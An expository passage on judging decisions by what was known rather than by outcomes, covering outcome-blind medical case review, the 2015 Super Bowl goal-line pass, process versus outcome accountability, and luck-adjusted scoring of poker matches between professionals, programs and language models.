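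These preliminary results come from ten participants, so they cannot show how common such reactions are. They do suggest that having reviewers write down their assessment before they learn the outcome would be a practical safeguard. Everyone, including the reviewer, can then see any later change of emphasis.

### What reviewers can still infer

Hospitals often choose cases for review because something went wrong. Hutchinson et al. (2013) tested a structured method of reviewing care on the notes of people who had died in hospital. Removing the death from such a file does little to hide the outcome from a reviewer who knows how the hospital selected the file.

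One remedy is to mix in control cases that ended well. If a hospital reviews 20 patients who died together with 20 similar patients who recovered, a reviewer knows only that there is a 50% chance a given patient died. This is still much higher than the death rate for most conditions, so some suspicion will remain. A random sample of all patients would remove it, but reviewers would have to read many routine files to find a few serious problems. Plaum and colleagues favour evaluating cases whatever their outcome, partly because poor care can go unnoticed when the patient recovers.

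Control cases also help the hospital work out what caused the harm. Suppose reviewers find a delayed scan in 12 of the 20 deaths and 11 of the 20 recoveries. The delays may still need fixing, but they were about as common in both groups, so there is little reason here to blame them for the deaths. Reviewers who looked only at the deaths might have blamed the delays.

### Records that someone wrote afterwards

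A case file can contain traces of the outcome even after someone removes the ending. A doctor who writes up a consultation after hearing that the patient collapsed may include reassuring details they would otherwise have left out. Ansell and Samuels worry similarly about authors who rewrite a design once they know the findings. The best protection is to use only entries with a reliable time stamp from before the outcome.

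Knowing the outcome can also bias researchers who extract information from old files. Doctors use the HEART score to estimate the risk of a serious heart problem in patients with chest pain, and part of the score depends on how suspicious the patient's history seems. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* warns that researchers who know a patient had a heart attack may rate the history as more suspicious. The score would then seem to predict heart attacks better than it does.

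Missing entries are harder to deal with. In *Hindsight bias in medicolegal expert reports*, an expert witness points out that a doctor may have done things without recording them. Zwaan and Singh (2015) add in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* that the notes may not include the doctor's reasoning.

In one of their cases, a woman came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Her doctor considered a blocked bowel but discussed with her trying a constipation medicine first, to spare her the radiation and cost of a scan. She returned the next day, and a scan found a blockage caused by a hernia. Most of the experts who discussed the case thought the doctor should have ordered the scan earlier if her symptoms had made a hernia likely, but that waiting could have been good practice if a hernia was very unlikely. Because the notes recorded the doctor's reasoning,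 a reviewer could assess the choice without knowing about the hernia.

### When hiding the outcome discards evidence

In another example from Zwaan and Singh, a doctor diagnoses flu in a patient with a cough and a mild fever, and two days later a second doctor finds pneumonia. The pneumonia may have developed in between, or the first doctor may have missed signs of it in the chest. If the notes don't mention a chest examination, the outcome is evidence about which of these happened.

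Suppose 50 of 1,000 such patients had signs of pneumonia that a careful examination would have caught. Of these 50, 40 return with pneumonia within two days, compared with 19 of the other 950. Before the outcome is known, the chance that a patient had detectable signs is 5%. Among those who return with pneumonia, it is 40 / (40 + 19), or about 68%. A reviewer who never learns the outcome misses strong evidence that the doctor overlooked something.

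After the reviewer has recorded a rating, the hospital can reveal the outcome. The reviewer may then change the rating, but must name a fact missing from the record that the outcome makes more likely. For example, the reviewer might say that the patient probably had audible signs of pneumonia, which is a good reason to look again at the first doctor's examination and ask that doctor about it. That the patient nearly died is not enough to change the rating. Revealing the outcome could let bias back in, so the hospital should keep both ratings and compare how often they differ after good and bad outcomes.

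### A procedure for outcome-blind review

The following steps combine these safeguards and apply to business or policy decisions as well as medical ones. The reviewer can be a person or a language model.

1. **Choose the cases.** Select them at random or by a rule that ignores outcomes. If the review has to include known failures, mix in similar cases that ended well and don't tell reviewers which are which.
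2. **Cut the file.** Ask someone who will not rate the case to keep only what the decision-maker could have known at the time. For the bypass patient, the file would include the 8% risk of death, his symptoms and his wishes, and end before the operation.
3. **Set the questions.** Before anyone reads the file, decide what reviewers will assess, such as the options considered, the use of the evidence and the fit with the person's aims. Use a graded scale, since many decisions are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.
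4. **Rate independently.** Have each reviewer record a rating, the reasons for it, an estimate of the main risks and any important information missing from the file.
5. **Reveal the outcome.** Do this only after saving the first ratings. Allow a change only if the reviewer can explain what the outcome suggests about the information available at the time, and keep both versions.
6. **Learn from the outcomes separately.** Compare the estimated risks with what happened across many cases, and use any difference to improve the odds that people rely on next time.

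## A goal-line pass in the 2015 Super Bowl: assessing a decision by what was known

Everyone knows how the notorious goal-line pass in the 2015 Super Bowl ended, so the outcome can't be hidden from reviewers. To judge the decision fairly, they have to reconstruct what the coaches knew before the play.

In American football, the attacking team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards or reach the end zone, where carrying or catching the ball scores a touchdown. Late in the 2015 Super Bowl, the championship game, the Seattle Seahawks trailed the New England Patriots 28 to 24. They were one yard from the end zone with 26 seconds and three downs left. A touchdown, worth six points, would put them ahead, but a three-point kick would not.

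The obvious choice was to hand the ball to Marshawn Lynch, a powerful runner who had just gained four yards. Instead, head coach Pete Carroll and his assistant Darrell Bevell chose a short pass. Malcolm Butler, a little-known New England defender, reached the ball before the receiver and caught it. The interception gave New England the ball, and New England won.

WGBH (2015) collected reactions the next day, including one that called the pass the worst play call in Super Bowl history. ESPN's Ian O'Connor wrote that Carroll had needed only "a little common sense". According to *Pete Carroll concedes 'worst result of a call ever'*, the coach replied that nobody would have thought twice about the call if the receiver had caught the ball.

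### The clock and the last timeout

The clock keeps going after a run if defenders bring the runner down on the field, but it stops after an incomplete pass, one that nobody catches. A timeout also stops it, and Seattle had one left. Communications of the ACM explains why this favoured passing first. If Seattle ran first and failed, it would have to use its timeout, and the clock might expire after a second failed run. An incomplete pass would stop the clock without a timeout, so Seattle could then run, call its timeout and run again.

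Vikings Territory's *Super Bowl XLIX Thoughts and Why Judging a Call is More Complicated* found that in similar situations, an average of six seconds went by when the team called a timeout and 17 when it didn't. Two failed runs would therefore have left Seattle about three seconds to start a third, so the coaches could not count on running three times.

### The chance of scoring

*There Was a 3.1% Chance of an Interception* (Goldner, 2015) gives the results of plays from the one-yard line since 2000. Runs scored 53.9% of the time and passes 48.3%. Defenders intercepted 3.1% of passes and sacked the passer (tackled him before he could throw) on another 4.4%. Runners dropped the ball on 3.1% of runs, and their teams lost it about half of those times.

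These rates are enough for a rough calculation. About 44.6% of runs neither score nor lose the ball, so the chance of scoring with two runs is 0.539 + 0.446 × 0.539 = 77.9%. The same method gives the chances for the other plans:

| Plan | Chance of a touchdown |
|---|---|
| Run, then run | 77.9% |
| Pass, then run, then run | 82.7% to 85.9% |
| Run, then pass, then run | 86.1% |

The second row gives a range because the figure depends on the effect of a sack. The lower figure assumes that a sack on the first of these plays would have ended Seattle's chances, and the higher one assumes that it would have used up the timeout but lost no yards. The true figure is somewhere between the two.

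Passing first was therefore better than relying on two runs, but perhaps slightly worse than running first and passing next. But the estimate in the last row is probably too high, because New England would have expected a pass once Seattle had no timeouts. If that expectation cut the pass's scoring rate from 48.3% to 40%, the run-then-pass plan's chance of success would fall to 84.4%, in the middle of the range for passing first.

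A touchdown would not have guaranteed Seattle a win. In an earlier playoff game, Seattle took the lead with 34 seconds left and still lost, so the coaches had reason to leave New England as little time as possible.

### Why analysts disagreed

Anderson (2026), in *Should the Seahawks Have Run?*, used a Markov decision process, a method that finds the best choice in each situation by taking into account the situations that could follow. Princeton CITP's *In Partial Defense of the Seahawks' Play Calling* and Vikings Territory compared sequences of plays directly. All three models favoured passing first over at least one plan that began with a run:

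| Model | Assumed scoring rate, run / pass | Running first | Passing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | 60% / 45% | 84.15% | 84.30% |
| Vikings Territory | 68.7% / 47.9% | About 90% (two runs) | 93.5% |
| Princeton CITP | 85% / 50% | 97.75% (two runs), 98.06% (run, pass, run) | 97.90% |

Anderson finds passing and running almost tied. He assumes that defenders intercept 5% of passes. By his model's figures, running becomes better once that rate exceeds about 5.3%, although Anderson puts the threshold at 7–8%. Princeton CITP assumes that runs succeed far more often than they have in the past. It concludes that the pass was reasonable but that passing one play later would have been better.

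Goldner thought Seattle probably should have run, and estimated that this would have raised its chance of winning by about 5.6%, but he rejected the idea that the pass was the worst call ever. Grantland's *Super Bowl Wrap-up* also called the pass a bad decision. Across the league over five years, runs scored only slightly more often than passes (54.1% against 50.1%), but Seattle was among the best teams at short, powerful runs and New England was the worst at stopping them. However, Lynch had scored on only five of his 12 attempts from one yard out in three seasons.

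The assessment of the decision can depend on which data are used. Before the Super Bowl, teams had thrown 108 passes from the one-yard line that season without an interception. One season is too small a sample to establish that passing carried almost no risk. Even if defenders intercepted 1.9% of such passes in the long run, about one season in eight would have no interceptions.

In NESN's *NFL Analytics Experts Break Down Seahawks’ Infamous Pass In Super Bowl XLIX* (2016), ESPN analyst Brian Burke opposed the pass because the attacking team commits more fouls on passes than on runs, a risk the simple models leave out. A foul by Seattle could have moved the ball back ten yards, while one by New England would have moved it forward only a few inches. Sandy Weil, another analyst, thought Seattle had lost the game earlier by wasting two timeouts.

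John Urschel, a professional player who was also studying for a doctorate at MIT, doubted that there was one right call. A team that always runs from the one-yard line is easy to defend against, so the best strategy may be to run and pass at random in some proportion. If both teams have chosen their proportions well, running and passing should give about the same chance of winning, because otherwise the attackers could gain by choosing the better play more often. We can therefore tell little from a single pass about whether the coach had the right proportion.

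Small differences between models deserve little weight. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) describes a recommendation for another game that an analyst labelled "strong" because it raised the estimated chance of winning by 3.6%. In the Seattle calculation, changing only how sacks are treated shifts the answer by 3.2 points. The evidence suggests the pass was a reasonable choice in a close decision. It risked losing the game at once, so a psychology textbook from Macmillan goes too far in calling it a "free third play".

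### Comparing a choice with what else was possible

Runs from the one-yard line fail almost half the time, and nobody knows whether Lynch would have scored if he had been given the ball. Many critics nevertheless compared the interception with a touchdown by him. Even if he would have scored, that would not make the pass a bad decision, because the coaches could not have known it.

A counterfactual assessment instead compares the expected value of the choice, here the chance of winning, with that of the best available alternative. On Goldner's estimate, which is one of the least favourable to the coaches, choosing the pass lowered Seattle's chance of winning by about 5.6 percentage points. The interception lowered it far more. According to Grantland, Burke's model put New England's chance of winning at 12% before the play and 99% after it. Most of that 87-point swing came from luck and from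 how well the players carried out the play. Programs that analyse games such as poker can make a similar comparison for each move.

The assessment also depends on which alternatives the pass is compared with. Some of its defenders compared it only with running twice, which makes the pass look clearly right. A fair assessment also has to consider running first and passing second, but it should include only options the coaches still had. They had already used timeouts that would have helped, and a reviewer should assess that mistake separately.

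New England's coach, Bill Belichick, also made a debatable choice when he let the clock run before the pass instead of calling a timeout. Grantland called this baffling even though New England had won. If Lynch had scored on the next play, a timeout would have left New England about 50 seconds to reply instead of about 15. In *Last Patriots-Seahawks Super Bowl a testament to Bill Belichick’s genius*, Souhan praises the choice for confusing Seattle into a risky pass. Belichick may have intended that, but the interception doesn't show that he did.

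### Six elements of a good decision

Howard compared a decision to a three-legged stool. The legs are what a person can do, knows and wants, and logic holds them together. In their book *Decision Quality* (2016), the decision analysts Carl Spetzler, Hannah Winter and Jennifer Meyer expand this into six elements. The table applies them to Seattle's decision:

| Element | Evidence a reviewer would ask for | Where judgment remains |
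|---|---|---|
| Frame: what the decision is about | Whether the coaches were choosing one play or planning three | How far back the review should go |
| Alternatives: the options | Which runs and passes they considered | How many options a coach can compare in a few seconds |
| Information: facts and probabilities | Scoring and interception rates, and which defenders were on the field | Whether to rely on league averages or on small samples for these teams |
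| Values: what the person wants | How they weighed scoring soon against leaving New England time to reply | How to compare aims that have no common measure |
| Reasoning: how the choice follows from the rest | The calculation or argument behind the pass | Which complications, such as fouls, the model should include |
| Commitment: readiness to act | Whether the players knew the plan and had practised it | Whether a failure came from poor preparation or poor execution |

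Spetzler and his colleagues hold that a decision is only as good as its weakest element, so a reviewer should rate each element separately. An average could hide a serious gap. Even with excellent statistics, the decision would have been poor if the coaches had overlooked a better play. Vikings Territory suggests one possibility, a play that would have let the quarterback choose between running and passing after it began.

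Values are fairly simple here because both teams wanted to win, and most of what the coaches cared about affected their chance of winning. The bypass patient had to decide how to weigh years of life against pain, which he could not work out from survival rates.

A review should assess how well the play was executed separately from the decision to call it. Goldner thought a better throw, or a receiver better prepared for contact, would have produced a touchdown or at worst an incomplete pass. If so, Seattle should practise the play more, whether or not it was the right call.

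### What a record made at the time would contain

The coaches gave different reasons after the game. In *What went wrong on the Seahawks' final play?*, Carroll says that New England had sent in players suited to stopping a run, so he wanted to pass on second down and then run twice. In *Anatomical view of the worst play call in Super Bowl history*, Graham quotes Bevell as saying they wanted to use up the clock. Both accounts may be true, but neither shows how much each reason mattered before the interception.

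A decision record settles this by listing the options, probabilities and reasons before anyone knows the result. Coaches have no time to write one between plays, but they can prepare a plan for common situations before the game. Seattle's might have read:

- **Situation:** second down, one yard to go, less than 30 seconds and one timeout left.
- **Options:** pass, run, run; or run, pass, run.
- **Estimates:** a run scores 54% of the time and a pass 48%, with a 3% chance of an interception.
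- **Choice and reason:** pass first, to save the timeout and keep New England guessing on the next play.
- **Change the plan if:** the defenders leave an easy path for a run.

A reviewer could check these estimates against the data available before the game, then ask whether the choice followed from the estimates. Over many games, the team could also check whether runs that it rated at 54% scored about that often. With 40 such runs, the standard deviation of the observed scoring rate is about eight percentage points, so the team could not reliably distinguish a true rate of 54% from one of 48% after one season.

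### Answering for the process or the result

An organisation that keeps such records can use them to decide whom to praise or promote. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) describes accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, and for what. People answer for their results under outcome accountability and for how they reached a decision under process accountability.

Process accountability protects people from bad luck, but it doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that it improved judgments in fairly simple tasks but not in more complex ones.

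*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments and found no significant overall difference between process and outcome accountability. People performed better under process accountability in simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, and better under outcome accountability in complex tasks, by 0.48. These averages are unreliable because only three experiments used simple tasks, results varied widely within each group, and the listed sample sizes do not add up to the stated total of 1,080.

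One of the nine took place in a forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015. In it, 1,850 people estimated probabilities for up to 137 questions about events such as a North Korean missile test. The organisers randomly assigned forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both equally. Half of the process score came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and linking to sources. For the other half, trained forecasters rated the written explanations without seeing the probabilities.

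The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | How often their explanations led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
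| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The gap in accuracy between the first and last groups was modest (d = 0.23) but grew during the season. Individual forecasters differed less than the group averages did. Process accountability produced more persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group had written the explanation.

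The tournament suited outcome accountability because forecasters answered many questions and regularly learned how they had done, so luck could average out. A coach who makes one such call in a Super Bowl gets no comparable feedback. The tournament's result supports scoring people on outcomes when they make many similar decisions, but not judging Carroll by one interception.

Holding people accountable for how they make decisions does not stop them from dwelling on outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and a colleague found that people who had to answer for how they made decisions reacted more strongly to near wins and near losses than people who answered only for results. They also put less money into investments that had nearly failed. A near failure can reveal a real risk, but it may also be due to luck.

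### When good paperwork hides a bad decision

A serious objection to process reviews is that they reward people for looking careful. Someone can list weak alternatives to make a favourite look good, or choose probabilities that support a decision already made. The tournament gives this worry some support, because the process group wrote the most persuasive explanations but made the least accurate forecasts. Deliberate box-ticking probably does not fully explain this result, because the organisers did not tell forecasters exactly which activities counted. Developers who train AI systems with process-based rewards also risk rewarding reasoning that only looks good.

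The analysis in Communications of the ACM carefully sets out what could follow a run or a pass and concludes that passing was right, but it deliberately omits interceptions and fumbles. A reviewer who rewarded neat reasoning would still rate it highly, when it should be sent back for ignoring what could lose the game.

Reviewers can make records harder to fake by having someone else propose an alternative and by checking the main probabilities against independent data. They can also ask what evidence would have changed the choice. If the coaches would have passed even with a 20% chance of an interception, the 3% estimate in their record had little influence on their decision.

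## Poker matches against AI: removing luck from the score

Analysts of the Seahawks' pass had to estimate the odds from past games. In poker, analysts can calculate the chance of each card and use it to remove much of the luck from a player's results.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm relied on this when they tested Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer gradually turns up five shared ones. Players bet between deals, and anyone who won't match a bet folds, giving up the hand. Two players must bet before the deal. The larger of these forced bets, the big blind, is the usual unit for measuring wins and losses.

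Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describe the match. The 13 professionals who took part had each won at least $1 million at poker. Five at a time played against Pluribus, for a total of 10,000 hands. The big blind was $100, and everyone started each hand with $10,000, so a loss did not carry over into the next hand. The luck-adjusted score comes from their paper, and the raw score from Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*:

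| Pluribus's score | Big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips actually won or lost | −7.0 | 8.8 |
| Adjusted for luck | +4.8 | 2.5 |

The standard error measures how far luck typically moves an average from its true value. If Pluribus was 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands better than its opponents, it would still have been behind after 10,000 hands about 29% of the time, so the raw loss is weak evidence that it played worse.

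The adjusted score is stronger evidence, though not overwhelming. A program no better than the professionals would have had a 2.8% chance of scoring that high, and the 95% confidence interval is about −0.1 to 9.7. In a second experiment, which also favored Pluribus, the professionals Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Together they lost 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands after adjustment, with a standard error of 1.5.

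News reports did not always distinguish between the two scores. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* reported that Pluribus "raked in" about $480 from its opponents every 100 hands. That figure is adjusted for luck; in actual chips, Pluribus lost about $700 every 100 hands.

### Playing the same cards twice

The simplest way to reduce luck is to deal the same cards twice and swap the players' seats. Suppose Ann gets two aces against Ben's two kings and wins $60. In the replay, Ben gets the aces and wins $40. Ann is $20 ahead, although each held the aces once.

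If Ann's result on one hand has variance σ² and her two results have correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. For two unrelated deals, ρ is 0 and the variance is 0.5σ². Duplicate deals make ρ negative, because good cards in the first hand mean bad cards in the second. If ρ is −0.6, the variance falls to 0.2σ², so two duplicate hands are as informative as five unrelated ones.

People would remember a deal if they replayed it from the other side, so human matches need teams, with a teammate playing the other side at a separate table. Programs can replay a deal without any record of the first time. In the experiment with Ferguson and Elias, Brown and Sandholm replayed every hand with a copy of Pluribus in the human's seat, then subtracted the copy's result from the human's. The copy played against identical programs, so its expected result was zero and subtracting it favoured neither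 side. Developers can use a similar method in training by giving competing attempts the same random events.

### Subtracting luck that has a known average

Another method needs no replay. It uses a control variate, a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the result and has a known average. If v is the result, w is the control variate and ω is the average of w, then:

adjusted result = v − c(w − ω)

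Here c is a constant that the evaluator chooses. Since w − ω is zero on average, subtracting any multiple of it leaves the average result unchanged, but it does change the variance:

Var(adjusted) = Var(v) + c² Var(w) − 2c Cov(v, w)

The covariance, Cov(v, w), measures how much the two quantities move together. The variance is lowest when c = Cov(v, w) / Var(w), which leaves 1 − r² of the original variance, where r is the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance. The correlation has to be about 0.95 to remove 90% of it, which reduces the number of hands needed to a tenth.

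In an example game, a player is equally likely to get a high card or a low one. With a high card she wins $12 or $4, depending on the betting, and with a low card she breaks even or loses $8. All four results are equally likely. For the control variate, an evaluator guesses that a high card is worth $10 and a low card −$6, an average of $2. With c = 1, the adjustment subtracts $8 from every result with a high card and adds $8 to every result with a low one. The last column shows the adjusted results if the evaluator gets the guess backwards, valuing a high card at −$10 and a low one at $6.

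| Card and betting | Actual result | Adjusted, rough guess | Adjusted, backwards guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| High card, betting goes well | $12 | $4 | $20 |
| High card, betting goes badly | $4 | −$4 | $12 |
| Low card, betting goes well | $0 | $8 | −$8 |
| Low card, betting goes badly | −$8 | $0 | −$16 |
| **Average** | **$2** | **$2** | **$2** |
| **Variance** | **52** | **20** | **212** |

The average is $2 in every column, even with the backwards guess. The rough guess cuts the variance by more than half, while the backwards guess quadruples it. The best constant for the rough guess is 48/64 = 0.75, which lowers the variance to 16. The remaining variance comes from the betting.

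### Correcting for every card

A hand of hold'em has several chance events because the shared cards are dealt in stages. In *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) corrected for all of them with a method later researchers call the advantage sum. The method needs a value function, which estimates how much a player will win on average from any situation. At each chance event, the evaluator subtracts the value of the cards dealt from the player's score and adds the average value of all the cards the dealer could have dealt.

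Suppose the average deal is worth $0 to a player, but she gets cards worth $20. The betting then raises the value of her position to $30. The last card helps her opponent, and she loses $50.

1. For the first deal, subtract $20 and add $0, a correction of −$20.
2. For the last card, subtract −$50 and add $30, a correction of +$80.
3. The adjusted result is −$50 − $20 + $80 = $10.

The $10 is the amount the betting added to her position, from $20 to $30. She lost the hand, but her adjusted score still shows a gain because the loss came from the last card. Some of that gain may be due to her opponent's mistakes, as in any contest.

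For each card, the evaluator subtracts the value assigned to the card dealt and adds back the average value over the possible cards. Each correction therefore averages zero, so the adjustment stays unbiased whatever numbers the value function contains, provided that the evaluator fixed them before the deal. A poor value function makes the adjusted score noisier but does not favour either player.

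The first poker version, DIVAT, calculated its values by having programs with a fixed strategy play out the hand. A 2009 successor, MIVAT, could use any value function, including one learned from earlier hands. Both corrected only for luck in the cards.

### What AIVAT adds

Luck comes from players' random choices as well as from the cards. Strong players vary their actions at random, as football teams do with runs and passes, so a program may bluff (bet with weak cards) at an unlucky moment. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that corrects for this too if the evaluator knows the probability of each action.

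Suppose a program bluffs 25% of the time in a certain situation and checks (passes without betting) the other 75%. Its opponent happens to hold strong cards, so a bluff is worth −$20 and a check −$4, for an average of −$8. If the program bluffs, AIVAT adds $12 to its score, the difference between −$8 and −$20. If it checks, AIVAT subtracts $4. These corrections average zero, because 0.25 × $12 = 0.75 × $4. The program could not see the opponent's cards, so AIVAT treats bluffing against this hand as bad luck. Bluffing too often in general still lowers the program's score, because it lowers the average.

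AIVAT also uses the program's strategy for cards it didn't hold. The opponent can't see the program's private cards, so they would have responded to the same bets in the same way whatever those cards were. The evaluator can therefore average the result over all the hands that the program might have bet the same way, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. Correcting only for the cards lowered the standard deviation by 18%, while AIVAT lowered it by 69%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many. That reduction can make a match worth holding. In an earlier contest, the program Claudico lost to four professionals by a huge margin of more than nine big blinds per 100 hands, yet the result was only marginally statistically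 significant after 80,000 hands over seven days.

In the Pluribus match, nearly all of the improvement depended on private information about the program. When Kim and Sandholm applied an existing method that corrects for the cards alone, the standard error fell only from 8.8 to 8.5, and Pluribus still appeared to be losing. Their own method, which gives less weight to hands whose values are uncertain, reduced the standard error to 7.5. Confirming that Pluribus outplayed the professionals therefore requires the program's action probabilities, which Brown and Sandholm had but the published hands do not include.

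People can't state exactly how often they would bluff, so AIVAT works poorly for individual human players. To score each professional, Brown and Sandholm used a simpler adjustment that subtracted the hand's average value, given everyone's private cards. They also paid the professionals between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand based on their luck-adjusted results, which is consistent with the informativeness principle.

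### Stopping a match early

Evaluators may still want to stop a match once the answer seems clear, since each extra hand costs money. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) studied 71,439 hands that 15 language-model configurations played against a fixed opponent. AIVAT lowered the variance by a median factor of 54. The earlier reduction was only tenfold, probably in part because Burch and colleagues used a crude value function that could not distinguish most card combinations.

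Stopping early is risky with ordinary statistics. A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true score if the evaluator checks it once, at a time chosen in advance. Checking after every hand creates many more chances of a false result due to luck. In a simulation where the players were equally good, stopping at the first favourable interval produced a false winner 61% of the time.

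A confidence sequence avoids this by using wider intervals. The chance that any of them excludes the true score is at most 5%, however many the evaluator checks, so the evaluator can stop whenever the current interval is narrow enough. Li and colleagues combine confidence sequences with AIVAT and allow the value function to improve during the match, as long as it learns only from earlier hands. Others can check the claim if the evaluator publishes the adjusted results and the stopping rule.

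They tested two kinds of confidence sequence, and each has a drawback. The first relies on a large-sample approximation. With it, raw scores needed a median of 74 times as many hands as adjusted scores to reach a precision of one big blind per hand. But in repeated resampling, it missed the true adjusted score about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The second kind gives an exact guarantee if the evaluator can prove a limit on the size of any result. Its intervals extend at least 4B × ln(40)/t on either side, where B is that limit and t is the number of hands. Players in these matches could lose up to 200 big blinds in a hand, so reaching a precision of one big blind takes at least 2,951 hands, however little luck remains in the scores. Adjusting the scores reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of only 1.37. This comparison is only illustrative, because an adjusted result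 could in principle exceed 200 big blinds.

A precision of one big blind per hand is also very coarse. It equals 100 big blinds per 100 hands, while the leading language models differ by only a few big blinds per 100 hands. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many hands, so ranking those models still takes thousands of hands.

### Where language models stand

The company GTO Wizard sells poker training and has built a program that plays close to an unbeatable strategy. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had language models play it at two-player no-limit hold'em, for 5,000 hands each. The models had no calculators or other tools. All the scores below use AIVAT, and the margins are standard errors:

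| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| A simple program that always folds | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |

For comparison, strong professionals win about five big blinds per 100 hands against their usual opponents. GPT-4 lost about twice as much as a player who folded every hand. The gap between GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 is only half its standard error, so even after adjustment, 5,000 hands are too few to tell which is better.

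Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands with the usual prompt, but 5.7 when given rules written by expert players for each situation. Slumbot, a former champion program, lost 19.4 to the same opponent. The rules also reduced Claude Opus 4.7's loss from 17.0 to 8.7, but its standard errors are large enough that luck could explain the improvement. As of June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* still stated that no major language model had won. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

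A score can be nearly free of luck and still miss some bad decisions. GTO Wizard's program does not adapt to its opponents, so it never exploits a predictable one. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who notices the pattern. Provost and colleagues found that language models were predictable too. GPT-5.3, for example, made a large reraise before the shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold.

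*Poker Arena* (2026) goes beyond a single score and rates models on nine aspects of play, including how well they choose bet sizes. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* found that cautious and aggressive models could both do well, so it would be a mistake to judge models by their style.

### A chatbot tournament scored in chips

In 2025, nine language models played a five-day poker tournament whose results were not adjusted for luck. According to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*, each model started with $100,000 in play money, and they played 3,799 hands with a $20 big blind. TechPlugged's *OpenAI’s o3 beats Google, Meta, and Grok in an all-AI poker tournament* lists profits of $36,691 for OpenAI's o3, $33,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $28,796 for Grok.

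The gap between first and second was $3,050, or about four big blinds per 100 hands. For a rough estimate of the role of luck, the raw standard error from the Pluribus match implies a standard deviation of about 8.8 big blinds per hand. Over 3,799 hands, the standard deviation of a player's total is √3,799 times as large, about 542 big blinds, or $10,800. The standard deviation of the difference between two players' totals is about $15,300 if their results are independent. The actual gap was a fifth of that, and two equally good players would finish at least this far apart about 84% of the time.

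The tournament therefore gives almost no reason to rank o3 above Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without adjusting the scores for luck, it would take almost 400,000 hands for a gap of this size to reach two standard errors.

This estimate probably understates the effect of luck. The models started with 5,000 big blinds each, compared with 100 in the Pluribus match, so they could win or lose far more in a single hand. TechPlugged reports that o3 won three of the five largest pots. Its total profit was more than three times the estimated $10,800, which is better evidence that it played well than its lead over second place. But a few very large pots could also account for much of that profit.

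### Choosing the value function afterwards

Luck adjustment can produce false results if the evaluator chooses the value function after seeing the cards. Suppose a player in the game with high and low cards gets six high cards in ten hands. A dishonest evaluator who has seen the cards values a high card at −$1,000 and a low one at $0, an average of −$500. Every high card now adds $500 to her score and every low card subtracts $500. Over the ten hands, this adds $1,000, or $100 a hand. If the evaluator values a high card at +$1,000 instead, the same cards lower her score by $100 a hand. Neither value function would be biased if the evaluator had chosen it before the deal, because the player would be just as likely to get six low cards.

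Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this on the published Pluribus hands. They gave the value function a separate adjustable number for each situation and tuned the numbers to make the adjusted scores vary as little as possible. Each of the 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands. Poker players consider a win rate of 10 immense. The players also can't all win, because every chip one player wins comes from another.

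Kim and Sandholm then tuned the value function to produce whichever verdict they chose. For every player, they found one version that showed overwhelming statistical evidence of winning and another that showed overwhelming evidence of losing, from the same hands. A low standard error therefore does not protect against this kind of manipulation. Kim and Sandholm stress that Brown and Sandholm's result was correct and that they know of no published study that made this mistake.

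An honest evaluator could make this mistake too, since adjusting the value function until the scores look less noisy seems like an improvement. The remedy, which resembles preregistration, is to fix the value function before the match or update it using only earlier hands.

### Why most decisions can't be scored this way

The method needs a usable value function and known probabilities for the chance events. A bad value function only adds noise, but a wrong probability biases the score. Suppose high cards come up 60% of the time, but the evaluator, using the rough guess, assumes 50%. The correction is −$8 for a high card and +$8 for a low one, so it averages 0.6 × (−$8) + 0.4 × $8 = −$1.60. Every player looks $1.60 a hand worse than she is, however many hands she plays.

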